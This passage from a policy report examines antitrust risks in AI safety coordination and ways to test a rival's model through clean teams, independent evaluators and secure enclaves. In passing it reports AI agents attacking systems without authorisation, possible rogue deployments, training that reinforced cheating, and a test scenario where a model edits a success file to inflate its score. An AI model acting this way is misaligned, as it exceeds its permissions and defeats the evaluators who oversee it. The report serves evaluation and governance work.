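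Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported a more commercial use of the Forum. The three companies were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk, against the terms of service, to train a competing model. Comparing signs of such an attack is like banks comparing signs of fraud, and is fairly well justified. The companies would take a greater risk if they also agreed which customers to cut off, because that could look like a joint boycott. A clean team wouldn't remove that risk, because here too the objection would be to the agreement itself.

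In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic had already urged regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits. Developers have cooperated since then despite the uncertainty, though it may have made them share less.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 4 September 2026, legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their letter may be politically useful, but it does not protect companies from federal antitrust law.

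Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the pace at which companies improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
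2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, without an agreement with a competitor. The legal problem is the limits on progress. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He also wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

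OpenAI had taken a somewhat different position in June in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which said that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should set the pace of AI. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably to Amodei's essay, as did Elon Musk of SpaceX. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

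On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action in a federal court in California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want treble damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The alleged harm falls on paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Subscribers would get less for the same price if models improved more slowly.

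Omnicare lost its case against two insurers because it had only circumstantial evidence of an agreement. The *Buist* plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They say the companies agreed "in public", and rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake, which may be wise, since a sincere motive wouldn't excuse an illegal restriction of output.

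The companies can answer that praising a proposal is different from promising to follow it, and that Amodei described the limits on progress as something still to be arranged. Lehane's statement is more awkward for them. It helps the plaintiffs a great deal if the companies discussed how fast to release better models, but very little if the weeks of work went into exchanging warnings and testing models. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the models would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe.

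The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. Competitors may lawfully ask Congress for a new law, even together. But if a court gave the plaintiffs' argument much weight, a cautious company would have a reason not to seek legal advice or voice its doubts in public. The plaintiffs' claims are still only allegations, and antitrust class actions usually take years.

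Congress was meanwhile considering a smaller change. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would exempt AI developers from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still debating that bill's contents in early December.

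The Trump administration derided the companies' own request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This goes far beyond the senators' protection for threat information, and seems to go beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Someone could consistently support the senators' bill and reject the companies' request.

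By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He adds that a White House accord had recommended industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators, so the administration's objection to an exemption doesn't extend to outside inspection. A legal speed limit would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to obey a statute doesn't need an agreement with its competitors.

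### Exemption, guidance or the law as it stands

Felstead makes the fullest case for changing the law. He would amend the joint research Act to permit pauses linked to a specific danger, such as a newly found vulnerability, under a transparent process with time limits and reviews. For information sharing, he suggests copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange signs of a cyberattack without breaking antitrust law. That Act has an expiry date, so its protection depends on renewal. Some AI warnings arguably fit its existing wording. Warnings about a stolen password or a hacking attempt fit well, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen has little to do with cybersecurity.

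Agencies could act faster than Congress. The FTC and the Justice Department could cover AI safety in the collaboration guidelines they have been considering since February 2026. A developer can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In November, most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or such letters. One asked for prompt replies.

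The Chamber had asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so these experts were addressing the hardest case. Those who opposed an exemption gave different reasons. Some thought the rule of reason could separate real safety work from a cartel. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, because developers had shown they wouldn't put safety first on their own. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors, and another objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, citing the engineers' case. At least one expert was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

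Other critics distrust the companies more than the legal tool. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that companies can structure safety talks without one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that an industry should police itself. It also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company gains from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, even if its fears are sincere.

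Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks developers have more room to exchange safety information than the argument over a waiver suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. His view is persuasive for warnings and tests, where a company can describe in advance who will see what. Developers could ask for a letter on a standing procedure before they need it, since a review lasting months would be useless to a company that has just discovered a dangerous flaw.

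But a business review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs brought *Buist*. Only Congress can reliably protect companies from such suits, which is the best argument for a narrow exemption covering threat information. The case for exempting an agreement to slow down is weaker, because companies would be choosing how much competition their customers get. A statute could impose the same delay on every company without leaving that choice to the market leaders.

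## Using clean team procedures to evaluate a rival's AI model

When one AI developer tests another's model, both have secrets to protect. The owner wants to hide the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The owner also wants to hide how it trained the model and what an unreleased version can do. The tester wants to hide its questions and how it grades the answers. If the owner saw the questions, it could train the model on them, by accident or on purpose, and a good score would then be weak evidence of the model's ability. In a test for a dangerous ability, the owner could train the model to fail.

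Both sides also need to trust the result, which is harder than in a merger. A buyer can check a target's sales figures against its bank statements, but a tester has no such second source, so the owner could supply a weakened model undetected. The owner can't easily tell whether the test questions were fair if it never saw them.

Testers have mostly had to choose between using the owner's API and getting the model's weights. The API is the connection that customers' software uses to reach the model, and the owner can read any questions sent through it. Owners almost never hand over the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in order to keep a test secret.

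### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the hardest part of this problem by testing only models that were already public. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API. Each company also relaxed some of its own safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

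OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. Its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. The Claude models' safeguards were also somewhat easier to get around with prompts than those of o3 and o4-mini. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

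A developer's private tests can mislead even when the developer is honest. In one set of attacks, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for the grading program's mistakes. In another test, OpenAI reused conversations its staff had designed to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which probably skewed the results in Claude's favor. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

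Neither company put its weights, training methods or unreleased models at risk. The exercise left out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it, according to TechBriefly. But each company exposed its questions by sending them through the other's servers. That probably did little harm in a single exercise whose results they meant to publish, but it would ruin a test that somebody wanted to reuse.

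Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's API access, citing a breach of its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Even so, the episode shows a difficulty with this kind of testing, because a safety tester and an engineer who wants to copy a model can use the same API.

Developers don't need a rival's cooperation to test models that are already on sale. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as well as its own. But a warning is most useful before release, when outside testers need the model's owner to give them access.

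### A test with an independent evaluator

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, compete for the same customers. Alder has an unreleased model and wants a credible outside check on whether the model could break into computers. Birch has the best tests for this ability and wants early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. They hire an independent evaluator, each paying half the fee in advance, and plan to swap roles in three months.

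The evaluation tests whether the model can, without human help, exploit security flaws that would take an experienced specialist about a week to find. The agreement starts from this single question, as a clean team's data request should. Birch supplies 40 small programs, each with an unpublished flaw, and keeps ten more in reserve. The model gets five attempts at each program, or 200 in all, and a program counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

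Alder and Birch also agree on three bands before the test. Breaking 4 or fewer programs counts as low, 5 to 15 as moderate, and 16 or more as high. If they set the bands after the test, each would know which limits suited it.

Alder must connect its model to the test properly, because a badly connected model looks safer than it is. Birch therefore provides three practice programs that don't count towards the score. Alder also gives the evaluator a fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if the file is altered. The evaluator can later use the fingerprint to check whether Alder released the model it submitted.

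The evaluator names six people for the team. None of them builds models or owns shares in either company, and none may take a research or product job at a developer for 12 months afterwards. Alder assigns two engineers to keep the model running, and Birch assigns one test author to answer questions about the tests. Nobody else at either company may see the programs being tested or the model's answers.

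The model stays on Alder's computers, and the evaluator's team connects to it from a separate network. This protects the weights, but Birch's programs have to pass through Alder's machines. Alder promises not to record them, a practice known as zero logging, and its two engineers each sign the promise. Birch has no good way to check that they keep it.

The model's automatic score is 17 broken programs, which puts it in the high band. But when the team reads the transcripts, it finds that in three of these cases the model edited the file where the test records a success instead of exploiting the flaw. The corrected score is 14, which is in the moderate band. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to review transcripts for this kind of cheating, which may become more common as models get better at solving problems.

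Birch receives only the score band, "moderate". Alder receives the band and a private report on the types of flaw its model exploited, including the three attempts to cheat. Before that report goes out, Birch's test author checks it for clues about the programs. Alder's outside lawyer checks whatever goes to Birch. Either may ask the evaluator to remove a secret, but neither may change the band, and the evaluator adds a sentence on whether the removals affect its conclusion. If Birch asks whether the score was nearer to 5 or to 15, the evaluator doesn't answer, because several small answers could together reveal confidential information.

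| | Alder | Birch | Evaluator's team | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds them | No access | Can use the model but not copy it | Stay with Alder |
| The 40 programs | Promises not to record them | Holds them | Full access | Evaluator deletes its copies |
| Transcripts | No access | No access | Full access | Evaluator keeps one sealed copy for 90 days, then destroys it |
| Report on types of flaw | Receives it | Checks it for clues to the programs | Writes it | Alder keeps it |
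| Band | Receives it | Receives it | Decides it | Everyone keeps it |

The sealed copy is for settling disputes. If Alder claims that a faulty program inflated its score, a technical arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance can read the relevant transcripts. If the released model has a different fingerprint, Alder must explain what it changed, and Birch may ask for one retest on the ten reserve programs. If the model attacks a real computer during the test, the evaluator must be allowed to warn the computer's owner and the authorities without waiting for anyone's approval.

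### METR's access to unreleased models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come fairly close to this arrangement. In February and March 2026 it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could publish.

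METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The exercise exposed unreleased abilities and internal practices to METR's staff, but the companies didn't have to show them to one another. The raw reasoning was sensitive too, because a competitor with enough of it could train a model on it. Apollo Research, another evaluator, would reduce this risk by working on the developer's own machines and limiting how much text can leave them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

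METR's internal rules resemble those of a clean team. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. New staff get individual training. The policy also covers casual remarks. Staff should avoid saying that no developer has a model close to being able to do some task, because a careful listener could infer what METR had seen in private.

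The companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication. METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have left the exercise without METR announcing it. Companies could also remove their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, explaining that its work depends on good relations with them.

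A competitor in Birch's position would want stricter terms. If Alder could withdraw quietly after a bad result, Birch would learn only about good results. Their agreement should let either side withdraw before the first attempt and require the evaluator to announce any later withdrawal.

Letting a developer review the text is easier to defend. Before METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, it removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR listed these removals afterwards and said none had changed the conclusions. Listing removals is sensible because readers can then judge whether the missing material was likely to matter.

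### The same test in a secure enclave

In the arrangement with an evaluator, Birch still has to trust Alder not to record its programs. A secure enclave, which is a hardware-protected computing environment, could replace that trust. It is designed to keep code and data from the machine's operator and to show remote users which code is running.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip then signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Before sending any files, Alder and Birch compare that fingerprint with the one for the software they agreed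 on, a check called remote attestation.

That would be enough if both sides could read all the software. But the code that runs Alder's model may contain trade secrets, and so may Birch's grading code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A tool then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave, such as adding two tables of numbers. This lets Birch approve code it can't read, with some confidence that the code won't send Birch's programs to Alder.

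In the enclave version of the test, Alder and Birch rent an enclave from a cloud company and check its fingerprint. They practise with a dummy model and dummy programs, then encrypt and upload the real ones. The test starts only after both companies approve the code. The 200 transcripts leave the enclave encrypted, and only the evaluator has the key to read them. The enclave then shuts down, which destroys the temporary key. Alder's two engineers no longer handle Birch's programs, so nobody has to rely on their promise not to record them.

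Even with encryption, people still have to agree on the test, including whether 40 programs are enough and whether a score of 15 should count as moderate.

Someone also has to check the code, because an enclave runs exactly the software that both sides approved, including any mistakes in it. If the list of approved operations includes one that can write to an outside disk, the hidden code could use it to copy the questions there.

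A person still has to approve outputs because the result itself can reveal secrets. If Alder's hidden code could influence a score that the enclave reports as 42.3917%, the last few digits could encode a clue about Birch's programs. Reporting only low, moderate or high leaves almost no room for this. The evaluator also has to read the transcripts, because otherwise the model's three attempts to cheat would leave it in the high band.

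Using an enclave can also cause new disputes. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off, so if Alder rents it and the test stops after 150 attempts, Birch may suspect that Alder stopped it because it expected a bad result. The agreement could require the test to start over on a neutral company's account after any interruption. Attestation shows which software ran, but not whether Alder uploaded the model it plans to sell, so the evaluator still has to compare the fingerprints of the weights.

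### Enclave pilots in 2024 and 2026

The software non-profit OpenMined tried this method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, or about 4% of that time. People spent the rest preparing and approving the work.

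The pilot put no real secrets at risk, so it couldn't show whether companies would trust an enclave with theirs. The tester could also see the model's full architecture (the way its parts fit together), which a developer would often want to hide.

The first test with real secrets took place in summer 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, supplied questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could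 not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research. The pilot therefore showed that the method could work, but outsiders learned nothing about how safe the model was. A competitor would need to know at least what range the result fell in before it could use such a test to make decisions.

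The protection was also weaker than designed. Running the model entirely on openly available code would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code remained hidden and nobody could check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, although much less than if it had sent its questions through the API.

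| Exercise | Secrets at risk | Secrets not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each tester's questions | Weights, training methods, unreleased models |
| Enclave pilot, 2024 | None, because both sides used public stand-ins | Anthropic's models, the institute's secret tests |
| METR and four developers, 2026 | Unreleased abilities, raw reasoning, internal practices | Probably the weights, since METR describes access to models but not copies |
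| Enclave pilots, 2026 | Weights of a released model, unused questions | Unreleased abilities |

Google's model had been on general sale for about a year and fitted on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between processors might reveal something about the model. Encryption slows the computing by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. These also take up much of the effort in setting up a clean team.

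Testing is easier when the two sides don't compete. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). A hospital has little use for a stolen model, but Birch could sell one.

### Where the comparison with a merger fails

Cool-off periods work for prices because prices go out of date, but stolen weights will run as well in three years as they did on the day of the theft. Better models will reduce the stolen weights' commercial value, but a stolen model that can break into a hospital's computers will still be able to do so.

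Nobody can recall copied weights either. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei has said that developers who publish their weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. A thief's copy would be at least as hard to control. A certificate of destruction gives little assurance, because one forgotten copy is a complete working model.

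The other secrets in a test lose their value at different rates, so one cool-off period can't suit them all. Information about what an unreleased model can do loses much of its value once the model is on sale. A training method may stay useful for years, and an engineer can remember the main idea, as Intersil's designer did with the sensor pattern. Test questions lose most of their value as soon as the model's owner sees them.

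Incentives also differ. A buyer in a merger has a reason to follow the rules, because a leak could delay the deal or damage a business it hopes to own. Alder and Birch will still be competitors after the test, so Alder would benefit from seeing Birch's questions and Birch from learning how Alder trained its model. Swapping roles every few months helps, since a company that cheats can expect the other to cheat or walk away next time. But that threat is weak if one leak is worth more than years of cooperation, as a copy of the model's weights might well be.

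Governments could have even stronger reasons to use what they learn. A state that obtained a rival country's best model might gain a military advantage worth more than any later test. Propel could sue Phillips 66 in a court that both companies had to obey, but two states may have no such court. Neither state is likely to let the other's inspectors search its computers for copies of the model.

An enclave only partly solves this problem, because its protection depends on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not colluding against the user. Companies can often accept that assumption. But a government may be able to order both to cooperate, so a foreign state would have good reason to distrust an enclave that runs on that government's territory and uses chips from its companies.

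States can more easily agree on how to test models. NAAIMES (2026), a network whose members include France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US, has published advice for outside evaluators on each step of a test. With shared methods, each country could test its own models and share only the results. The others would have to take those results largely on trust, but no country would have to send its model weights abroad.

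Experts are also scarce. Merging companies can choose from many law and accounting firms, but few people can judge whether a model is hiding an ability, and many of them have worked for a leading developer or may want to. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. METR says it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator that works for many competitors learns a lot about all of them, as consulting firms do. Barring evaluators from jobs at developers for 12 months would protect the developers' secrets, but it could also drive good people out of evaluation.

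Evaluators try to protect their independence by limiting what they accept from developers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and computing credits. AVERI also accepts credits but refuses cash from leading developers. Brundage has suggested that developers could pay for audits without choosing the auditor, or contribute to a common fund.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a somewhat similar solution in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), his Frontier AI Standards Body would test models before release, funded by the industry and supervised by the US government. An evaluator with guaranteed funding and access could push back harder against redactions than one that depends on being invited back.

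### What carries over

As in the UnitedHealth case, it is safer to keep a secret out of the exchange than to restrict who reads it. Most safety tests need the model's answers and not its weights, so nobody on the evaluator's team should be able to copy the weights. For some tests that need more, such as those that examine a model's internal calculations, the evaluator's code can run where the weights are stored, as long as only approved results come out.

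A narrow purpose also helps, because it gives the owner a reason to refuse requests unrelated to the danger. Alder can let the evaluator test for hacking without discussing its release date. But an owner can also use a narrow purpose to avoid an awkward subject. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. That subject was important, because OpenAI's own analysis found that training had reinforced complex cheating. Any published result should therefore include the agreed scope.

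A list of named readers is at least as useful here as in a merger. If Birch's questions turn up in Alder's training data, the leak is much easier to trace if only nine people had access to them. The list should include the engineers who run the computers, since they may be able to see more than the evaluators. It should also include AI agents that read transcripts or check code, because an agent can copy files much faster than a person can.

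Reviewing outputs also works, provided there are limits on what the model's owner can remove. Lawyers in a merger can remove almost anything the buyer doesn't need, but the owner in a safety test may want to remove the finding that others need. Alder should be able to keep confidential how its model works, but not whether the model is dangerous. If the two sides disagree about a sentence, the arbitrator should decide within days, since the model may be about to go on sale.

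A breach plan needs a different response for each secret. If Birch's programs leak, Birch can retire them and use its reserve, as long as the evaluator tells it quickly. If Alder's training method leaks, the company can isolate whoever read it and preserve the records for a lawsuit. If the weights leak, Alder can't retire them, and a lawsuit would come much too late. Other developers, the government and likely victims would need to know what the stolen model can do. The evaluator may be one of the few organisations that could tell them, so its agreement with Alder and Birch should permit this in advance.
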